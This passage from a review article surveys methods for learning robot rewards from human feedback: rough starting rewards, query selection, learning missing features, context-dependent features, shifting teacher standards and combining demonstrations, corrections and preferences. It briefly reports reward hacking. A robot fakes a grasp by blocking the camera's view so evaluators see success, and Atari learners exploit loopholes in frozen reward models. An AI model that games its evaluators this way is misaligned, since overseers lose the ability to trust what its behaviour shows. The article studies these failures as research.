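A rough reward can also mislead. For a walking task, GPT-5 wrote one that gave up to half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height, and the correction first had to cancel that reward. In another test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the formula. The robot still learned to press the button every time, because the correction network receives the value of r₀ as an input and can learn that lower values are better. But on a door-unlocking task, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed formula than with PEBBLE.

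The rough reward seems to help most when the learner would otherwise never reach the key part of the task. In one experiment, the team trained policies in simulation with labels from a program and then ran them on a real robot arm. The rough reward was the negative distance between the hand and the object. After 800,000 training steps, the success rate at pushing a cube was 95% with the correction method and 90% with PEBBLE. When the arm had to pick the cube up and carry it to a target, the success rate was 95% with the correction method and 0% with PEBBLE.

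Five volunteers also labelled clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 preferences. The learner with a rough reward improved faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each clip's total reward above it, to guide labellers when they were unsure. This matters for an unskilled learner because its clips are hard to tell apart. The volunteers did not simply follow the totals. Cao and colleagues report that in comparisons like one shown in the paper, most labellers chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy. Still, the study doesn't show how well people would have judged the clips from the video alone.

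### How the learner can lose a good start

Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the *actor*, which is the policy, shifts towards actions the critic rates highly. If a skilled actor starts with an untrained critic, the ratings it follows are more or less random.

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to medium performance, replaced its critic with a new one and continued training. Performance fell as the policy forgot what it had learned. They add that a critic needs examples of both good and bad actions to train on.

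Their remedy leaves the old policy unchanged and uses it to guide a new one. Suppose carrying the coffee takes 40 steps. The guide controls the arm for the first 35, and the new policy learns to finish the job. Once the pair succeed often enough, the guide controls only the first 30 steps, then 25, until the new policy does the whole task. The new policy can perform worse than the guide at first without damaging the guide, and its practice starts close to the goal.

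In theory, a guide can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose a lock needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only when it opens. Random choices open it about once in a million attempts. If the guide can bring the learner to the last choice, then to the one before it, and so on, the learner needs only a few attempts at each. Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, on the condition that the guide visits the situations the best policy would visit, even if it chooses the wrong actions there.

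Their method learns from a known reward, not from people. The danger may be greater with human feedback, because the reward model also starts untrained. The Atari team dealt with this by training the learner on the demonstrations again after the first 500 labels, this time with rewards from the reward model. The learner's value estimates were then no longer based on random rewards when it started to practise. RECAP likewise trains its value function before using it to improve the policy.

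### Questions about behaviour the learner has given up

Even when the start works, labels can be out of date, because methods such as PEBBLE choose clips from everything the learner has done, including behaviour it abandoned long ago. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple task where a point had to move straight to a goal. The usual selection methods often picked clips from parts of the map that the current policy no longer visited. Labels on those clips might have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the learner's next attempts.

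To address this, Hu and colleagues asked only about recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and drew half of the learner's training data from them too. With the same number of program-generated labels, this method outperformed PEBBLE on all six simulated walking and balancing tasks. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the learner's full history.

This complicates the case for varied practice, because a learner that has practised widely has more irrelevant behaviour that can end up in questions to the teacher. It also suggests that a teacher shouldn't use much of her limited feedback on the starting behaviour if the learner will soon move on from it. SDP avoids some of this waste by keeping its 50,000 random steps out of the pool of questions.

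### When the start limits what people can judge

A teacher can only compare the behaviours she sees. Suppose the coffee arm starts from demonstrations that pass the laptop on the left, but she would prefer a route on the right. She sees slightly wider and narrower routes on the left, and her answers help the arm choose among them. But any gradual change towards the right would first take the cup over the laptop, which she would mark as worse. The arm could therefore settle on a very good route on the left and not reach the side she prefers.

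Asking only about recent behaviour would make this more likely. Hu and colleagues argue that searching the learner's full history finds better behaviour only by chance. Their results support that claim for walking, where a policy can improve gradually, but it may not hold for tasks with separate solutions, like the two sides of the laptop.

There is some evidence of the problem in Breakout, where scores depended heavily on whether the learner discovered tunnelling. The demonstrations didn't include tunnelling, and labels that favoured them made performance worse. Cao and colleagues also suspect that rewards inferred from demonstrations kept their learner close to the demonstrated trajectories, which would explain why these rewards did worse than the simple formula on most manipulation tasks. Varied practice carries less of this risk because it doesn't favour one solution. The learner can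 also replace its reference as it improves, which helped DemPref most when the first demonstration was poor.

### Where the gains come from

The table sets out which explanations each comparison leaves open. All of them gave the competing methods the same number of labels.

| Comparison | Teacher | Clearer human judgements | Extra information about the task | Easier optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
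| Demonstrations or none, Atari (Ibarz and colleagues) | Program | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Practice or none, four-legged walking (Lee and colleagues) | Program | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| SDP or none, 36 combinations (Muslimani and Taylor) | Program | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| SDP or PEBBLE, swinging up a pole or pendulum (Muslimani and Taylor) | 16 people | Possible | Possible | Possible |
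| Rough reward or PEBBLE, opening a window (Cao and colleagues) | Five people, with rewards on screen | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Practice comes closest to isolating a single cause, but more varied questions could have improved the reward model without making any one judgement clearer. In the table, only the comparisons with people could show clearer judgements, but they also changed what the learner knew at the start. They are therefore good evidence that a better start can save human effort, but weak evidence about why.

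Easier optimisation could account for a large part of the gains. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that all began with unsupervised practice and received the same number of labels from a program. Across six simulated tasks, the methods averaged from 43% to 94% of the score of a learner trained on the true reward, with PEBBLE at 53%. The best method, also called STAR, keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident about its few labels and makes the learner cautious about actions it has rarely tried. So better use of the labels and better training can make a large difference, even with the same kind of start and the same number of labels.

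In the test in the first column of Cao's results, the simulated teacher erred mainly on close pairs, so this test could in principle show the effect of clearer judgements. A learner with a rough reward may have produced clips that differed more, leading the teacher to make fewer mistakes. However, the team reported the learner's success rate but not the teacher's error rate.

A more direct experiment would show people clips from an unskilled, a half-trained and a skilled learner, collect the same number of labels for each, and measure how often the labels were right. Researchers could then fit a reward model to each set of labels and use it to train identical new learners. This last step can fail even with reward models from successful runs. When Ibarz and colleagues froze such models and used them to train new learners, the new learners did much worse than the originals in Hero, Montezuma's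 Revenge and Private Eye, because they found loopholes in the reward and no teacher was there to mark the resulting behaviour as bad. Labels on skilled behaviour may be more reliable, but an unskilled learner still needs some labels on its own mistakes.

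## Keeping the person's and the robot's information consistent

A label can be accurate and still mislead the learner, because the teacher may have judged something the robot did not measure. She may care about a laptop when the robot has a feature only for path length, or she may judge a video in which the gripper hides a cup. Metz and colleagues write that feedback depends on the teacher's background, the task and when in the interaction she gives it, and that current methods often fail to model these properly.

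### Detecting that a feature is missing

The coffee robot without a laptop feature misinterpreted every push away from the laptop as feedback about path length. Before it can learn the right feature, it has to detect that one is missing. Most methods fix β, the teacher's assumed reliability. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* instead estimates β together with the weights. If no set of weights makes the teacher's behaviour look much better than random, the estimate of β is low, and the robot treats this as a sign that its features are incomplete.

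Suppose the coffee arm has only the length feature, assumes that everyone dislikes long paths, and considers β = 0 and β = 2 equally likely. The teacher demonstrates the wide detour. Under these assumptions, she would choose it with probability 0.15 if β = 2, and with probability 0.33 if β = 0, because she would be picking at random. One demonstration raises the probability of β = 0 to 0.69, and three raise it to 0.91. If the arm also had a laptop feature and the careful teacher's weights, the probability of the wide detour at β = 2 would be 0.73, and the first demonstration would favour β = 2.

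The researchers tested this on a real arm that 12 people guided by hand from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the right weights. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for all weights.

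The method failed when a known feature happened to vary with the missing one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. So although a low β can reveal a missing feature, a high β does not prove that the features are right. Longer lists of features make such accidental explanations more likely. If the coffee arm also considered teachers who like long paths, it could give that explanation of the wide detour a probability of 0.57 at β = 2.

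A low β can also mean that people understand a feature differently from the engineers. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best motion was to lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt by that measure. The robot identified the right weights only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

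For pushes, the robot needs an estimate within moments, so the team used a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty for effort. If the person pushes with 5 units of force when 4 would have been enough, the bracket is 25 − 16 = 9. If 1 unit would have been enough, the bracket is 24, and the estimate of β is less than half as high. Someone who pushes that hard for so little change in the known features was probably trying to change something else. The more likely this is, the more the robot shrinks its usual update.

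Twelve other people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). The two performed alike when the feature was present. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the robot that estimated β, but they did not feel that it understood the task any better. Ignoring a push keeps a robot from learning something false but doesn't make it do what the person wanted.

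### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that has detected the gap can ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced a kind of feedback for this, the *feature trace*. The teacher moves the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, she starts with the arm directly above it and moves the arm outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

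Their method, FERL, trains a neural network that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Earlier states on a trace should have higher values than later ones, so the method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the feature instead of the reward. Training also brings the values of all traces' starting points closer together, and does the same for their end points. A single trace of 39 states, the average length in the team's tests, gives 741 ordered pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot then uses the push it could not explain to set the new feature's weight, leaving the other weights unchanged.

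A neural network could instead learn everything from demonstrations, but it must then infer both what matters and how much it matters from the same data, and demonstrations rarely pass through bad places such as the space just above the laptop. On three tasks with a real arm, Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, using up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states.

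Twelve people then taught three features to a simulated arm, which they dragged with a mouse because the pandemic prevented in-person sessions. Their features were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the researchers' own. However, all 12 had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In a real home, the teacher would have to work out what the robot lacks and how to show it, which is easy for distance from a laptop but hard for a feature like comfort. The network also struggled to learn from positions and orientations together, so the team trained each feature on only one of them, and someone had to choose which.

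The journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), applies the same idea before any mistake happens. The teacher first teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates the task to show how the features combine.

Traces are extra work for the teacher. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, instead learned features from what people do anyway when they customise a robot. In their study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot, by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. People tried out the options that interested them and ignored the rest. The method trains a network to place two options from the same group, tried or ignored, closer together than options from different groups. If d is the squared distance between two options in the network's output, the loss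 is

L = max(d(same group) − d(different groups) + α, 0),

where α is the margin by which the groups should differ. With distances of 1 and 1.5 and a margin of 1, the loss is 0.5.

With 42 new users, these features captured people's preferences better, and with fewer questions, than features learned from the robot's behaviour alone. But the method needs a large catalogue of acceptable behaviours for people to browse, so it is better suited to choosing a chime than to discovering that a robot should keep coffee away from a laptop.

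### When one motion has several explanations

A robot can learn the wrong feature even from a careful trace. If a mug stands beside the laptop, a teacher who drags the arm away from the laptop also drags it away from the mug. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes FERRET, a method that replays the same motion while the teacher moves virtual objects in extended reality until she finds the motion acceptable. If she slides the laptop 20 cm away from the path and leaves the mug where it is, the robot can rule out both the mug and the length of the path as the reason she objected.

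An edit leaves far fewer possible explanations than a push, but Ngui and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that only the moved object can explain such an edit. Sliding the laptop also takes it further from the mug, and a person might move whichever object is easier to move.

FERRET describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop right has the same effect on the model's input as moving the gripper left. FERRET's relational model receives distances chosen by engineers, along with labels such as "open", "fragile" or "hot". Its graph models work out distances and relations from the geometry, and one of them can also represent arrangements such as an open cup next to a laptop. The table compares both types of model with FERL in three scenarios.

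| What the robot should learn | Traces | Relational model | Graph models | FERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Moving the robot | Learned it | Learned it, one of them with more data | Learned it |
| Avoid the laptop | Editing the scene | Learned it | Avoided too wide an area | Found only small areas above the laptop |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Moving the robot | Failed | Failed | Failed |
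| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Editing the scene | Learned it | Avoided too wide an area | Failed |
| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | Moving the robot | More error with the closed cup | Almost no error with the closed cup | Could not tell the cups apart |

The second scenario is the best evidence for scene edits, because no model could learn the feature from moving the robot. Even there, only the relational model learned it well, and engineers had already chosen the distances it should use. The third scenario tested labels on objects and did not involve moving the objects. The team gave the models traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one.

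The researchers made all the traces themselves and left a user study to future work, so it is unknown whether people would edit the scene in ways the model can interpret, or when they would rather push the arm. The edits also show which object matters but not how much. The researchers suggest that people could stop an edit at the point where the motion becomes barely acceptable, which would help the robot estimate the object's importance.

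### When context changes how much a feature matters

An open cup makes the laptop matter more, but the teacher's priorities are the same as before. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that robots waste data when they learn a new reward for every such situation. Their method learns *calibrated features*, which adjust each ordinary feature to its context:

r(s) = Σ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s).

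Here φᵢ is the ordinary feature, φ′ᵢ is its calibrated version, which can depend on anything in the state s, and θᵢ is a weight that stays the same across contexts.

Suppose the calibrated laptop exposure is the exposure multiplied by how full the cup is. The careful teacher's weights, 1 on length and 2 on exposure, then lead to different paths for different cups.

| Cup | Cost of straight path | Cost of small detour | Cost of wide detour | Path chosen |
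|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.00 | 2.20 | 1.60 | Wide detour |
| Quarter full | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.60 | Small detour |
| Empty | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.60 | Straight |

A hasty teacher could give the same calibrated feature a weight of 0.2, and the arm would take the straight path even with a full cup.

A neural network learns the adjustment from *contextual feature queries*. The robot shows the teacher two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop. She can also call them equal, which is how she tells the robot that distance doesn't matter when the cup is empty. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary preferences between states.

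Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in simulation with a robot that carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil. The alternative methods had to learn the effects of context from general preferences. All methods received the same number of queries in advance. With only 5 to 10 further preferences about a new task, rewards based on calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate. The advantage was smaller when all three features in a task depended on context. When only one did, the method used all its advance queries on that feature, so the teacher had to know which one it was.

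In the simulations, the robot also sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, a case the team uses to motivate the method. This happened because the robot chose its queries at random.

Twelve people then answered 100 queries about each of two features. They rated every calibrated feature above the ordinary one, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 queries. However, they judged the features in a graphical interface, which is weaker evidence than if they had watched a robot use them. Six participants broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five different patterns. A manufacturer could start every robot with the most common pattern, but many owners would need to change it.

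### What the teacher can see

Even when the robot has the right features, the teacher may lack the information to judge its behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it had succeeded. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

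The choice model's grounding function was wrong because the learner treated each answer as a choice between two trajectories, when the evaluator was choosing between two pictures. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same, she can't prefer the real one. More labels from the same camera would not have helped, but a second camera or a touch sensor might have. The white lines solved the depth problem, but they would not show how hard a robot presses, which is also invisible in video of assistive care.

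Information on the screen can also change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people compared clips from a driving game after learning its rewards. In one example, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose a car is ten moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects none.

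| Clip | Points in the clip | Best possible total afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 37 | 3 |
| B | −3 | 40 | 0 |

The third column includes the points from the clip. A person who looks at the points will prefer A, and a person who looks at the regret will prefer B, even though both want the same thing from the car.

When the researchers displayed one of these numbers beside the clips, people's choices closely followed it. Displaying the number can't be a general remedy, because a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward. But the result means that any score shown on a labelling screen can affect the labels, so the reward totals that volunteers saw while judging the window-opening arm could have affected their judgments.

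Training people to judge by points or by regret also worked well. In a follow-up, however, when people had to apply their training to a new task, their answers did not conform to one of the rules, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. Rewording the question was the easiest change, but its effects were weaker and were significant only for some rules in some settings. The paper also cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system.

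### When the teacher's standard moves

People who watch a learner improve may start to expect more from it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog ignored the feedback and followed a script. In its first two attempts, it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it always took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

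| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the first step of the third attempt |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step therefore earned praise or punishment depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does.

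In the middle row, the dog behaves as it did before, so its advantage is zero, but people punished it, on average more harshly than a dog that had got worse. They may have been reacting to its failure to improve. The results are stronger evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour than that it equals the advantage.

If feedback does work roughly like this, pooling old and new ratings can undo the learner's progress. Suppose the careful teacher rates coffee trips by how much they improve on the arm's usual path. While the arm usually takes the straight path, she rates a small detour +0.8 and the first wide detour +1.4. The wide detour then becomes the arm's usual path, so she rates the next 19 of them 0. When the arm tries the small detour again, she rates it −0.6. The small detour now averages 0.10 and the wide one 0.07, so a learner that maximises average ratings would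 go back to the worse path.

MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this with COACH, a method that uses each piece of feedback f to change the policy π directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ now stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. Praise makes an action more likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing, so the teacher can stop giving feedback once the robot behaves well. The method keeps no store of old ratings to pool. It also has to allow for people's reaction time, which is typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The team's wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so by the time a person responded it had made 6 to 24 more. COACH therefore credits feedback to decisions from a set number of steps earlier. The robot learned five behaviours this way.

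Throwing away old feedback is wasteful when people's time is scarce. Comparisons are another way to handle changing expectations, because the teacher judges both clips at the same moment. Even if her expectations change, the wide detour is still 0.6 better than the small one, so old comparisons between them remain valid. This fits the study of Pepper's ball-and-cup game, where only people who gave star ratings reported changing their standards. Comparisons don't help if the teacher's priorities change, for example if she first wants a robot to stay upright and later cares only about speed.

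People also use ratings to communicate things the learner isn't designed to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative rewards, which they could attach to particular objects. Although the instructions described the rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot to pick it up. The learner treated these rewards as positive feedback on whatever it had just done.

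On average, about 70% of the rewards were positive, and most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. People also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they realised the rewards were working, whereas COACH expects feedback to taper off. A learner therefore can't assume that silence means approval, or that praise means the last action was a good one.

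### Naming or showing what the robot has misunderstood

Teachers adapt to what they believe the learner knows, so correcting those beliefs could help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026), the robot told people which feature it was unsure about. The method, ASQ, applies when the robot already has the right features but the demonstrations contain too little information about one of them. For example, a teacher who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

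The model of her demonstrations therefore gives each feature its own β:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(ξ)),

where θᵢ is how much she cares about a feature and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, a weight of 0 and a weight of 2 predict exactly the same demonstrations.

ASQ first uses a language model to filter out features that are unlikely to matter, such as distance from an apple. It then looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. Some features naturally vary more than others, so it compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations that did or did not pursue the feature. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. When ASQ combines the old and new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the named feature in the new ones and a low β for it in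 the old ones. For the other features, it assumes the reverse. In simulation, this worked better than asking about randomly chosen features.

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. Each tried three versions of the request and gave three demonstrations per task.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
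| Performed the task as it currently understood it | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better learned rewards than either alternative (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best trajectories, but the new demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse in the other two conditions. After watching the robot perform, people often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

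Most of the gain depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues treated all demonstrations equally, the reward fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But a robot that has given no explanation has no good reason to use that weighting, because it has no information about which feature the person had in mind. Naming the feature helps the person choose what to demonstrate and lets the robot interpret the demonstration as being about that feature.

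The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test ASQ's ability to find it. They also told participants all four goals of the task in advance. Naming the wrong feature could do harm, because the robot would then discount what the new demonstrations showed about everything else. And if the teacher doesn't care about the named feature, asking her to demonstrate it wastes her time. The team suggests that the robot first ask whether the feature matters.

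The explanations did not significantly reduce workload (p = 0.48). Five people preferred to hear the feature named, five preferred to watch the robot and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". In every condition, people guided the same arm through the same task three times, so the physical work was the same. If naming the feature saves effort, it probably does so by letting people stop after fewer demonstrations, but in this study they could not choose when to stop.

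## Choosing and combining kinds of feedback

A person who lives with a robot will probably give it more than one kind of feedback. She might demonstrate the coffee trip one day, push the arm the next, and press the stop button the day after. The robot can combine all three if it interprets each as a choice.

### Multiplying the evidence

For n pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the choice model gives:

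P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r).

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding function and β. Suppose the coffee teacher demonstrates the wide detour and later says she prefers it to the straight path. If β is 2 for both kinds of feedback, a careful teacher gives this demonstration and this preference with probability 0.73 × 0.94 = 0.69, and a hasty one with probability 0.20 × 0.31 = 0.06. If the robot starts out considering the two types of teacher equally likely, its probability that she is careful rises to 0.79 after the demonstration and to 0.92 after the stated preference.

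Multiplying assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent for a given reward. This assumption fails if the teacher answers the question by remembering what she demonstrated, because her answer then adds no evidence and the belief should stay at 0.79. It also fails if a single cause distorts several pieces of feedback. A teacher who can't see the laptop's edge from her chair will push the arm too little and also misjudge the videos, and the robot will treat these related errors as independent evidence.

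The product also leaves out her choice of which kind of feedback to give. If she switched the arm off when she could have nudged it, she may have thought that no nudge would fix the motion. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a meta-choice and model it with the same formula, using the available kinds of feedback as the options. The inference depends on how well the robot knows what was available to her, since she may have pressed the button because it was closer than the arm.

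### Which kind to ask for next

The robot can also choose which kind of feedback to request. It computes the expected information about the reward from each kind, as it did for pairs of clips, and requests the kind with the most. In the coffee example, with β at 2 and an even prior, a comparison of the straight path with the wide detour gives an expected 0.35 bits, and a demonstration gives 0.27. The demonstration gives less because the teacher may show the small detour, which reveals little about whether she is careful or hasty.

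In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best choice at first, and comparisons were best later. This is probably because a demonstration can rule out many possible rewards at once when the robot knows almost nothing. Once the remaining rewards differ on only a small part of the task, the robot can ask the teacher to compare two paths that those rewards rank differently. The selection formula treats all feedback as equally demanding to give, although Jeon and colleagues note that differences would be easy to include.

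Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give a theoretical argument for collecting demonstrations before asking questions, as DemPref does. The robot chooses its questions, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstrations. It gains nothing by delaying the demonstrations, because it has no influence over what they contain. They conclude that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse.

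This theorem compares two orders of the same feedback. It does not show that a demonstration is worth more than a question, or that the robot needs demonstrations at all. The proof is also incomplete for several questions, because the robot picks the best next question each time, which does not always produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues note that this method has no general guarantee.

They also account for the teacher's effort by subtracting a penalty from each question's expected information. The robot should stop asking when every question's expected information is less than its penalty. Suppose a comparison takes 10 seconds and the designers set the penalty at 0.01 bits per second of the teacher's time, so each comparison has a penalty of 0.1 bits. When the robot's belief that she is careful is 0.92, another comparison between a straight path and a wide detour is expected to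 provide 0.13 bits, so the robot asks. If she picks the detour again, the belief rises to 0.97 and the next such comparison is expected to provide only 0.05 bits, so the robot stops.

Designers could instead divide the information by the effort. If a demonstration takes 40 seconds, it yields about 0.007 bits per second in the coffee example, while the comparison yields 0.035. Designers then don't need to decide how many bits a second of effort is worth, but the robot still needs a rule for when to stop asking. Dividing can also favour quick questions too much, because ten similar questions yield less than ten times the information of one. Both methods require measuring effort, and time is only part of it, since a minute of steering a robot arm is more tiring than a minute of clicking.

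### How reliable the teacher is with each kind

These calculations need a value of β for each kind of feedback. Researchers have often used the same value for all of them, although a person may answer questions well and steer badly. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this matters.

They estimate β by calibration. They tell the teacher which reward to pursue, collect her feedback and find the β that makes it most probable. Suppose we ask someone to act as the careful coffee teacher, and she picks the wide detour over the straight path in 8 of 10 comparisons. The difference in reward is 1.4, so the estimate is

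β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 1.4 ≈ 1.0.

We would then repeat the exercise for demonstrations, and would probably get a lower number if she had to use a joystick.

In simulated grids, learners with a fitted β did much better than learners that assumed β = 1 when the teacher was very noisy, and almost as well as learners given the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

| β the robot assumes | Belief that she is careful, starting from 0.5 |
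|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 10 | About one in a million |

A robot that assumes too low a β learns slowly from a good teacher, but it can still revise its estimate. Ghosal and colleagues also present a proof that underestimating β is harmless when the teacher is perfect, because the true reward remains a best fit, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice model. In the coffee example, a demonstration of the wide detour fits an exposure weight of 3 better than the careful teacher's true weight of 2. The simulations are better evidence for the claim.

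Fitting β also helped with some non-random errors. It improved learning from simulated teachers who were short-sighted or who paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not from teachers who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

Which kind of feedback is most informative also depends on the teacher's reliability. Even when β was the same for every kind, comparisons were more informative at low values of β and demonstrations at high ones. An unreliable teacher who can demonstrate anything will often pick something uninformative, whereas a comparison can leave out the uninformative options, which is why the comparison beat the demonstration in the coffee example. Suppose instead that the teacher never errs, and that the robot considers a third possibility, a "moderate" teacher with an exposure weight of 0.6 who prefers the small detour. One demonstration would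 identify which of the three teachers she is, which is worth 1.58 bits, while one comparison can yield at most 1 bit. The usual advice to begin with demonstrations therefore depends on having a teacher who is good at them.

A wrong β can hurt learning both when the robot chooses what feedback to request and when it interprets the response. In one simulation, the teacher was excellent at comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both undervalued comparisons, and most of its loss came from requesting the wrong feedback. In another simulation, the robot overestimated the teacher's reliability with every kind of feedback, and most of its loss came from misinterpreting the responses.

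Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The team made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be hard to give. For each reward, it fitted β to the feedback on the other four. The fitted values improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. The study shows that assuming the same β for every kind of feedback can make learning worse. It cannot show which kind is better in general, because the team deliberately made demonstrations harder. It also counted every piece of feedback equally, regardless of how much time or thought it took.

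### One reward model for three kinds of feedback

Multiplying likelihoods is simplest when the robot has a short list of features and needs to learn only their weights. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) instead train a neural network to score each state, without a list of features. Their method turns demonstrations, corrections, and preferences into comparisons between trajectories.

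A demonstration ξ_d comes with no rejected alternative, so the robot makes some by bending the path smoothly at random. If ξ̂_d is one of these nearby alternatives, the loss is

L_D = −Σ E[log P(ξ_d ≻ ξ̂_d)],

where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, the sum runs over demonstrations and E averages over the alternatives. For a correction, the loss compares the teacher's version with the stretch of motion she replaced, and also with random variations of her version. For a preference, both trajectories already exist, so the robot needs no extra ones. Training minimises the sum

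L = L_D + L_C + L_Q,

where L_C is the loss for corrections and L_Q the loss for preferences. Designers can give one kind more influence by generating more comparisons from it. The robot then finds a path with a high score by direct optimisation, which avoids long trial and error next to a person.

The random alternatives serve as the choice set, which can wrongly include motions the teacher could not have demonstrated. If the coffee teacher can steer only the small detour, the loss trains the network to give lower scores even to variations that bend towards the wide detour. Mehta and Losey acknowledge this problem with the example of a person who cannot reach across the table, and suggest that her preferences might reveal the bias in her demonstrations.

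They first tested different mixes of feedback with simulated teachers, using the same algorithm and six interactions each time. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences led to better behaviour than six interactions of any one kind or an even split between any two. This is good evidence that variety helped in their two tasks. The ranking of the other mixes is harder to interpret. Corrections did well on their own, apparently because the robot updated after each one but learned from demonstrations only after receiving all of them.

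In the user study, 15 people taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. Everyone tried four methods, with six interactions per method.

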